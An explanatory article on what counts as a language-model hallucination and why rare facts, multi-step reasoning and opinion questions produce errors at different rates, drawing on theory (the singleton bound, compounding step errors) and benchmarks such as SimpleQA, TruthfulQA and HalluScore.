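# Which questions make language models hallucinate: rare facts, multi-step reasoning and opinion questions compared

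## What counts as a hallucinated answer, and how questions are sorted

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large collections of text to produce text. They make more errors on some kinds of question than on others. A model that can name the capital of almost any country may give an exact but wrong date for a little-known person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

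Researchers suspect three main causes of hallucinated answers: facts that are rare in the training text, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and questions that have no single correct answer. The evidence on these causes looks contradictory at first, largely because the studies do not all count the same thing.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. For example, it learns that Paris is the capital of France because "Paris" nearly always follows "The capital of France is". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text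 has no labels marking statements as true or false. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can recall from training without a search engine or a supplied document.

A newly pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual stages. The first trains the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it to produce answers that get high scores from a separate model, which has learned to predict people's preferences. Developers can use these stages to teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that it does not know, or saying that the question has no answer.

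Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to do this at length. A question's reasoning load is the number of dependent steps it requires, regardless of what the model writes. For example, "What is 17 times 24, minus the number of US states?" takes several steps even if the model replies with only a number, while a model can write three pages before answering a one-step question such as "What is the capital of France?"

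### False compared with what?

Specialists can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example. A user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because the reply is true.

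Huang and colleagues name a type of hallucination for each of the two standards. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or invents something that nobody can verify; one of their examples is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instruction, a supplied text, or the answer's own earlier steps. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris, the answer is true but doesn't follow the instruction. Faithfulness is the older sense. Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to 2019 research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, and it only later came to cover factual falsehoods in answers that have no source text.

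A third standard judges answers against the model's training data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) hold that a model which repeats a popular error from its training text is inaccurate but not hallucinating, since its output agrees with what it learned. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) likewise treats any claim that the training data do not support as a hallucination, so a lucky guess would count even if it were true. This standard usefully separates a model's failure to learn from faults in the text it learned from. But outsiders can rarely search a model's training data (Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia was in it), and a false answer misleads the user whether or not the training data support it. For questions asked without a supplied text, it is more useful to check answers against facts about the world.

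The definition also covers wrong calculations, because a wrong result that a model states flatly misleads the user much as a wrong date does. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes "50" as an answer to 5 + 5 × 5 among its examples of hallucination; the right answer is 30. One could call this a slip and not an invention, but if only invented facts counted, a question of pure reasoning could never produce a hallucination and could not be meaningfully compared with questions about rare facts.

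### Confident falsehoods and lost marks

A wrong answer must also be stated with confidence to count as a hallucination. A model that replies "possibly 1985, but I am not sure" and is wrong has made an error, but it has not hallucinated, because its stated doubt gives the reader a reason to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this strict reading in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty. Four said that their own work had done so.

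Tests differ in which answers they count as hallucinations. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of Arabic test questions, leaves out "I don't know" and hedged wrong answers. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's score from 100 and counts the whole remainder as hallucination. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA has a separate category for questions a model does not attempt, but it counts a wrong answer as incorrect even if the answer is hedged. For example, it marks as incorrect a reply that names the right footballer and then adds that a second man may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure".

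### Six kinds of question

The table gives one example of each kind of question relevant to the comparison. The long-tail example is adapted from SimpleQA, and the calculation, false-premise and subjective examples come from HalluScore.

| Kind | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact | What is the capital of France? | Paris |
| Long-tail fact | Whom did the British linguist Bernard Comrie marry in 1985? | Akiko Kumahira |
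| Calculation | Three consecutive whole numbers add up to 96. What are they? | 31, 32 and 33 |
| Several linked facts | What is the capital of the country that won the 2010 men's football World Cup? | Madrid |
| False premise | When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule? | It was never a colony |
| Subjective question | What is the color of happiness? | There is no single answer |

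A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training text. The name comes from the shape of the distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and an enormous number appear only once or twice. Calculations and linked facts both require reasoning, but they differ greatly in how much they rely on memory. The question about the three whole numbers contains everything needed to answer it, while the World Cup question requires the model to recall a winner and then that country's capital, so a mistake in the first step carries over to the second.

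A false-premise question assumes something untrue, and the typical failure is to accept the assumption and supply a date. Subjective questions ask for an opinion, a taste or a judgement, so a grader has no answer key and can mark only factual claims within the answer as false. Alansari and Luqman describe asking a model for an opinion it had changed its mind about. It replied that it used to think success depended solely on hard work. The model had no earlier period when it thought this, but they add that such replies can make a conversation more pleasant.

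These categories overlap. One HalluScore question is how much money a man originally had if he paid 450 riyals in zakat, the Islamic alms tax. The model has to recall the usual rate of 2.5% and then do a single division to get 18,000, so a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Another is in which year the singer Mohammed Abdu sang with Umm Kulthum, though they never performed together. Alansari and Luqman label this question as a false premise, deliberately misleading, needing reasoning, cultural and historical. Of the roughly 220 questions in the set that they label as needing reasoning, 121 are also labelled deliberately misleading. A high hallucination rate on the reasoning questions could therefore be due as much to misleading questions as to the reasoning required.

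### Three measures

Take a test on which a model gives *c* correct answers and *w* wrong ones and abstains *a* times. Three measures cover most of what the studies report:

- Error rate = *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate among non-correct answers = *w* / (*w* + *a*)
- Accuracy on attempted questions = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

The error rate is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a wrong answer. The hallucination rate among non-correct answers is the chance that the model answers wrongly, instead of abstaining, when it does not give the right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, reports this figure as the "hallucination rate", with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Accuracy on attempted questions, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", is the chance that an answer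 is right when the model gives one. All three measures treat hedged and unhedged wrong answers alike, so they measure hallucination in the strict sense only where the model states no doubt about its wrong answers.

Two hypothetical models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 30 wrong answers and abstains 10 times, while Model B gives 10 wrong answers and abstains 30 times.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
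|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30 / 100 = 30% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct answers | 30 / 40 = 75% | 10 / 40 = 25% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60 / 90 = 66.7% | 60 / 70 = 85.7% |

The two models tie on plain accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular evaluations use this kind of right-or-wrong grading, under which an abstention typically earns no more than a wrong answer. Counting every lost mark as a hallucination would also put both models at 40%. Four papers could report four different hallucination rates for the same answers from Model A: 30% as an error rate, 40% by lost marks, 75% among non-correct answers, and 33.3% by the rule in HalluLens, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did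 not refuse.

OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, is 99%, compared with 33% for the newer one.

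The measures can even rank two models in opposite orders. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku abstained on three quarters of SimpleQA and had an error rate of 19.6%, against 60.8% for GPT-4o. But of the questions it attempted, Haiku answered only 20.6% correctly, against 38.0% for GPT-4o.

The hallucination rate among non-correct answers can mislead when comparing kinds of question, because it ignores how many questions the model got right. A model might answer 95 of 100 easy questions correctly, get 4 wrong and abstain on 1, then answer 20 of 100 hard questions correctly, get 40 wrong and abstain on 40. Its rate would be 80% on the easy set and 50% on the hard set, although it gave ten times as many wrong answers on the hard set.

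### Sets of unequal difficulty

No choice of measure helps if the questions are not comparable. Suppose a model answers 40% of reasoning questions and 20% of recall questions incorrectly. This doesn't establish that reasoning causes more hallucinations than recall, because the gap may reflect only which questions were chosen. The error rate for reasoning could be close to zero if the questions were sums of two-digit numbers, or higher if they required much longer chains of steps. The rate for recall would likewise depend on whether the questions were about national capitals or the marriages of linguists. There is no natural unit for comparing the difficulty of a three-step problem with that of recalling an obscure date.

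Test builders deliberately use this freedom, since a test that every model passes cannot rank models. For SimpleQA, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Jackson and colleagues also filtered their questions for difficulty against leading models. Alansari and Luqman put 1,153 questions to 17 models and discarded every question on which two or fewer hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote another 500 aimed at weaknesses that the first round had exposed, including false premises and long-tail facts.

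The questions in the finished set were picked largely because they can make models hallucinate. Hallucination rates on the set are still fine for ranking models, but they are much weaker evidence about which kinds of question cause hallucinations, because the filter may not have cut every kind equally and many of the discarded questions were straightforward factual ones. Better evidence comes from changing one property of a question and keeping the rest the same, for instance by asking for the birthplaces of famous and obscure people in the same words, or by adding a step to a problem whose facts the model has already recalled correctly one at a time.

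## Theory: why rare facts and long derivations should fail differently

A model can get a stranger's birthday wrong because the date never appeared in its training text. It can also get a long calculation wrong even though it can do each step correctly in isolation. Theorists explain the first error with a statistical argument about missing data, and the second by multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right. The two explanations predict that different remedies will help, so experiments can test them.

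### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues set out the argument about missing data in their 2025 preprint and revised it for *Nature* in 2026. They start with pretraining and prove that a model can produce false statements even if its training text contains none. The proof compares two tasks, writing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid, and shows that a model that is bad at judging answers must also be bad at writing them.

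Consider every plausible sentence that gives some person a birthday. A few of these sentences are true and the rest are errors. For the judging task, make a test in which half the items are true sentences from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. If there are *E* possible errors, the model counts as judging a sentence valid when it gives that sentence a probability above 1/*E*. With *V* for the number of valid sentences, the theorem is:

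- Error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own sentences exceed the 1/*E* threshold and how often sentences from the training source do.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model wrongly accepts a false sentence, it generates that sentence with probability above 1/*E*, more than twice the sentence's 1/(2*E*) share of the test. If the model wrongly rejects true sentences, it gives each of them a probability below 1/*E*. A calibrated model generates sentences from below this threshold as often as they occur in real text, which is twice their share of the test. Since *V* is small compared with *E*, nearly everything it generates there is false.

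Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model's sentences cleared the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions of the training text, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it predicts real text very badly and its δ is large.

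### Facts without a pattern

A model judges badly when nothing in the data separates true from false. Kalai and colleagues call this case "arbitrary facts". Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of candidates and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and "I don't know" is also a valid response. Birthdays roughly fit, since knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers that never came up in it, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training finished. On those questions, no model can tell true answers from false ones better than a coin toss on average.

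We can estimate how often a question will concern a fact that the model never saw by using a simple method that Alan Turing found and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once. If we remove one birthday statement at random from a collection, the rest will fail to mention that person only if they appeared once. The share of one-off statements therefore estimates how often a new statement will be about someone the collection doesn't mention.

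Suppose a collection has ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three unknown people. The singleton rate is 3/10, so about 30% of further statements should concern someone new. Three of the five people appear once, but the rate is 30%, not 60%, because the denominator is the number of statements.

For *N* training examples, and at least *W* possible wrong answers to each question, the singleton bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

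- Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

A question about a birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so 2/*W* is about 0.5%. The next term depends heavily on the amount of data. The table is for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

| Birthday statements in the training text | (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 90.3% | no bound |
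| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 100 million statements, 20 million of them about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. This is an average over questions asked as often as they appear in the training text, so the error rate for obscure people alone could be much higher. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. It memorizes every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly among the candidates.

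That procedure makes errors only on facts missing from its training data, not on facts that appeared there once. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing. A real model may also fail to recall a fact that appeared once or even five times, but the theorem doesn't cover that failure. A test on little-known people will usually include both kinds of error.

The bound is also informative only for questions with many wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, so the correction 2/*W* equals 2 and makes the bound uninformative. Similarly, the general theorem gives no useful bound for opinion questions if most plausible replies are valid, because *V*/*E* is then large. This theory therefore gives no reason to expect hallucinations on opinion questions, except in any factual claims a reply includes.

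### What the bound takes for granted

The singleton bound extends a 2023 theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their model writes without a prompt and has no option to abstain. Their typical fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem has the same form, with the hallucination rate at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small corrections, and it rests on these assumptions:

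- The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes.
- Each document states at most one such fact, and every stated fact is true.
- Possible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- After training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. (Kalai and Vempala call this regularity, and also prove weaker versions.)
- The model is calibrated. Among claims that it generates with a given probability, that probability matches how often such claims appear on average in the source.

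The assumptions of a static world and error-free text make the model's task easier, since false or outdated training text would add errors. The regularity assumption is more doubtful. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. Many rare facts are also partly predictable. For example, a person's name is a clue to their country of birth.

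Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, defined as the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. Suppose there are at most *K* facts and *U* unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most *K*/*U*, so a model that ever produces a new statement almost certainly hallucinates sometimes. They also show that if *K*/*U* is one in a thousand, then with 99% probability at least 90% of the model's output outside the training data is false.

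This result requires neither calibration nor an assumption about how frequent the unseen facts are. Without the second assumption, the older theorem's bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually guarantees nothing, so it does not rule out that enough data would end hallucination. But when Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of the share of facts missing from the data, the new bound divides that share by *K* + 1. With a million facts and 20% missing, it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 0.00002%.

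The bigger limitation for comparing kinds of question is that this framework counts every statement outside the source as a hallucination, even a correct sum that nobody had written down before. The theorems assume that unseen claims are all equally likely to be true, which excludes such sums, so they apply to facts like what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is, but not to arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala likewise find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523.

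### Patterns that a better model can learn

Models still get systematic facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3; the right answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. The question contains the whole word, so no fact is missing. The task is difficult because the model receives text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters.

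DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably counts letters by spelling out the word in its reasoning trace and checking each letter in turn. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, if the two models had similar training data, R1 is a better model for this task. In learning theory, the letter-counting error comes from a poor model, whereas the birthday error comes from too little data. Writing out more text can therefore help a model count letters, but it can't derive a person's date of birth from their name.

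A poorly suited model can make many errors however much text it trains on. For example, a trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot distinguish cases where "her mind" should follow from those where "his mind" should. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong.

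Invented references to books and articles seem to be another such case. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, other papers and library indexes, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet made-up references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database made from the same text. If they are right, models can hallucinate even about facts that are too common to count as singletons.

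### When guessing pays

The singleton bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can bring the hallucination rate below it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it had a database of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ, so the theorem allows it. They attribute real models' continued guessing after further training to how tests score answers.

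Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *q* can expect this score from answering:

- *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *q* − *t*, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, but at 70% it would lose 0.2 points on average and should abstain. With no penalty, *t* is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Even a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, though it is almost certain to be wrong.

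The incentive to guess is the same for every kind of question, but it does the most harm when the model is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues show this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Given the questions alone, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for errors, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and the error rate by 55.9, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. The second set of answers would still rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

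The threshold describes what a well-calibrated test-taker should do, and current models don't fully follow it. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule with each question. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the penalty helps, but a model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

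### Errors that multiply

Long derivations fail for a different reason, which is that every step adds another chance of error. Let *r* be the chance that a model gets a step right when all the earlier steps are right. If *r* is the same at every step, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *r*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step derivation succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9%, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

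Small improvements in *r* therefore let a model complete much longer derivations, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues. Under these assumptions, the number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate *s* is ln *s*/ln *r*. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could handle derivations ten times as long.

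The formula usually assumes that errors at different steps are independent. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) makes this assumption and calls the result an upper bound on success, arguing that in practice one error makes the next more likely. That reasoning is wrong, because what happens after an error doesn't affect derivations that have none, and clustered errors leave more derivations error-free. If two steps each fail 1% of the time, 98.01% of derivations are error-free when the failures are independent and 99% when they always coincide.

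A more serious problem arises if *r* itself changes. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than the formula predicts. Carried-over mistakes cannot explain why error-free runs become so rare, so the steps themselves must get harder as the task grows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which small inaccuracies in the model's internal numbers grow with the length of the task and produce a wrong token once they pass a threshold.

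The formula is often applied to tokens instead of steps, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes long answers look too unreliable, because tokens are not equally risky. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. The paper argues from earlier studies that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. If an answer has *k* key tokens, each with an error rate *e*, and the others are nearly always right, its chance of being right is about (1 − *e*)ᵏ. An answer can then grow much longer without becoming much less reliable, provided that *k* grows slowly.

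Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted their formula to data, but the objection is convincing against the version of the theory that counts tokens. It is much weaker against the version that counts steps. A derivation that needs 50 dependent results has at least 50 places where a mistake matters, however few words the model uses between them. The theory therefore predicts that errors rise with the number of dependent steps a question requires, and not necessarily with the length of the answer.

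### Checking and repair

The formula *r*ⁿ also assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it checks each step, repairs a fraction *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *g* of the right ones. Its error rate per step becomes:

- (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*) + *r* × *g*

With *r* = 99% and 50 steps, as before, a check that repairs half the wrong steps and spoils no right ones raises the chance of success from about 60% to 78%. If the check also spoils 1% of the right steps, the chance of success falls to 47%, which is worse than not checking. Checking helps only when *f*/*g* is greater than *r*/(1 − *r*), where *f* is the chance that the check repairs a wrong step and *g* is the chance that it spoils a right one. For this model, *f* must be more than 99 times *g*.

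This helps explain why self-correction has a mixed record. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside help do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 got 66% of its answers right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7% of its errors. For whole answers, the break-even value of *f*/*g* is about 2 for GPT-3.5 and about 16 for the stronger model, because the stronger model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

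Models sometimes catch mistakes partway through an answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models continued reasoning traces that contained inserted errors, and they corrected the error in 27% of the continuations. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested recovered from some inserted errors, but success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding DeepSeek-R1. An inserted error may be easier or harder to notice than one the model made itself, so neither figure gives a value of *f* for ordinary use. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined corrections in a small reasoning model's traces, using only traces that reached the right answer. Most corrections barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it and a few raised it a lot.

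Mistakes left in the text have the opposite effect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each past error raises the chance of later ones, so the failure rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹. With a starting rate *q* of 1% and *c* = 0.05, the failure rate reaches about 11% by step 50. These values are illustrative because the paper does not estimate *c*.

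An outside check avoids most of the trade-off because it rarely rejects a correct step. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts. When a perfect checker rejected an answer, they located the error and resumed from the last thought before it. This self-correction gave a lift of 15–31%. A calculator similarly replaces an arithmetic step that might fail with one that almost never does.

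### What should help with each kind of error

Repeated sampling, or asking the same question several times, separates these errors well. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the most common answer from 11 independent attempts is right at least 75% of the time, and more often if the wrong answers differ from one another. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this kind of voting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Voting cannot recover a birthday missing from the model's training data, because nothing makes the right date more likely to be chosen than a wrong one.

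Theorists disagree about whether the wrong answers to such questions are consistent. Arbuzov and colleagues hold that gaps in knowledge produce the same error every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the opposite pattern, in which a model without the relevant knowledge gives arbitrary and incompatible answers. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday fit the second pattern. Both patterns probably occur. A popular misconception should produce the same error repeatedly, which gives the user no sign that something is wrong, while a fact that is simply absent should produce scattered guesses, whose inconsistency the user can notice.

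Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of warning by having models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Those figures imply that its error rate fell from about 44% to 14%.

Letting a model abstain should also help most with missing facts, if the model can tell when it is guessing. It should help less with long derivations, because a model that is 99% sure of each of 50 steps may not notice that it should be only 60% sure of the result.

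The table gives the predictions for a fact absent from the training text, a slip in a long derivation, and a task the model represents badly.

| Change | Missing fact | Slip in a long derivation | Badly represented task, such as counting letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A vote does not find the answer, but disagreement can reveal a guess | A vote helps if the right answer is the most common | Little help if every attempt has the same fault |
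| More thinking | Little or no help | Helps if checking repairs more steps than it spoils | Large help if the model can write the problem in a better form |
| Retrieval (looking up documents) | Large help if a document states the fact | Little help unless a step depends on a missing fact | Little help |
| Calculator | No help | Large help with arithmetic, none with choosing the right steps | No help, though a program that counts letters would solve it |
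| Permission to abstain | Fewer wrong answers, but no more right ones | Some help if the model allows for errors adding up | Little help if the model is confident and wrong |

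## Benchmarks that compare question types side by side

Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, test the same models on both rare facts and multi-step reasoning. Two large ones from 2026 give opposite results. On HalluScore, the set of Arabic questions, most models hallucinate slightly less on questions that need reasoning than on the set as a whole. On PRISM, reasoning tasks have the highest failure rate for 23 of 24 models. The results conflict mostly because the two benchmarks use different definitions of reasoning, missing knowledge and hallucination.

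### Where the type labels come from

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. When they asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it replied that you may develop arthritis. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the training text. They contrast it with a failure to learn, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the answer to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. They expected larger models to get better at multiplication but worse at avoiding popular errors, and the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

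Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in two steps. They wrote questions, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. The 817 questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. These categories describe topics and popular errors, and were not designed to separate the causes of hallucination.

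In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach for their Chinese benchmark, HalluQA. They wrote 450 questions to make GLM-130B and ChatGPT hallucinate, covering both ordinary factual errors and imitative falsehoods. Of the 24 models they tested, 18 hallucinated on more than half the questions.

Alansari and Luqman cite both sets to support HalluScore's question types, and they translated some TruthfulQA questions into Arabic. PRISM also contains 471 TruthfulQA questions, classified as wrong knowledge. Questions and categories that researchers devised to draw false answers from GPT-3 therefore still influence which types of question seem likely to cause hallucinations.

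### HalluScore's types and labels

Alansari and Luqman planned 13 types of question. They merged conspiracies, myths and the paranormal into "pseudoscience" and added calculations, and their final table has 11 types. There are 371 knowledge questions, 133 "confusion" questions and 69 with a false premise, but only 37 calculations and 20 subjective questions. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of how often a model hallucinates. If it hallucinates on ten of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

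Each question also has four yes-or-no labels, which can overlap:

- *Adversarial*: the wording deliberately misleads.
- *Reasoning*: the answer takes several steps of inference, or connects facts that the question leaves implicit.
- *Cultural*: the question concerns Arab customs, heritage, literature or language.
- *Historical*: the answer depends on people or events from before 1999.

Seventeen models answered the 827 questions without search or supplied documents. The prompt asked for short, realistic answers in Arabic. Human annotators checked all of the roughly 14,000 answers. They did not count hedged answers as hallucinations, but they did count answers with phrases such as "many people believe". The hallucination rate, roughly the share of all questions a model answered with a confident falsehood, ranges from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for Noon, an Arabic model with 7 billion parameters.

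Alansari and Luqman report that confusion and false-premise questions caused hallucinations in every model, and that knowledge questions had the lowest hallucination rates. One confusion question is which side of the road you should drive on, with no country named. Another is which Saudi city's name refers to an elderly woman (Jeddah, which means "grandmother").

Even the lowest rates are high, as can be worked out from the label counts. Of the 467 questions without the adversarial label, 365 are knowledge questions. Averaged over the 17 models, the hallucination rate is about 55% on these plainly worded questions and 61% on the adversarial ones. Qwen3-235B shows the reverse, with 64% on the plain questions and 54% on the adversarial ones. Even if it hallucinated on all 102 plain questions of other types, it must have hallucinated on at least 54% of the plain knowledge questions.

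### Reasoning questions against the rest

Alansari and Luqman call reasoning complexity a major source of hallucinations, citing four models that hallucinate on more than 75% of the reasoning questions: Noon, Jais, Fanar and OpenAI's o3. But those four hallucinate on 79% to 85% of the whole set, so their high rates aren't limited to reasoning questions. The table gives the rates for six of the models and the average for all 17.

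| Model | All questions | Adversarial | Cultural | Historical | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 31.1% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 34.7% | 45.5% | 37.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.7% | 60.8% | 69.8% | 61.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.5% | 53.6% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| Jais | 80.4% | 90.6% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
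| Average of 17 models | 57.9% | 61.0% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 54.8% |

Twelve of the 17 models hallucinate less on the reasoning questions than on the whole set, though the difference for one, the Arabic model Allam, is only 0.04 percentage points. On average, the hallucination rate is 54.8% on questions labeled as reasoning and 59.0% on the other 607, which is a cleaner comparison because the whole set includes the reasoning questions. The reasoning questions make up 27% of the set and account for 25% of the hallucinations.

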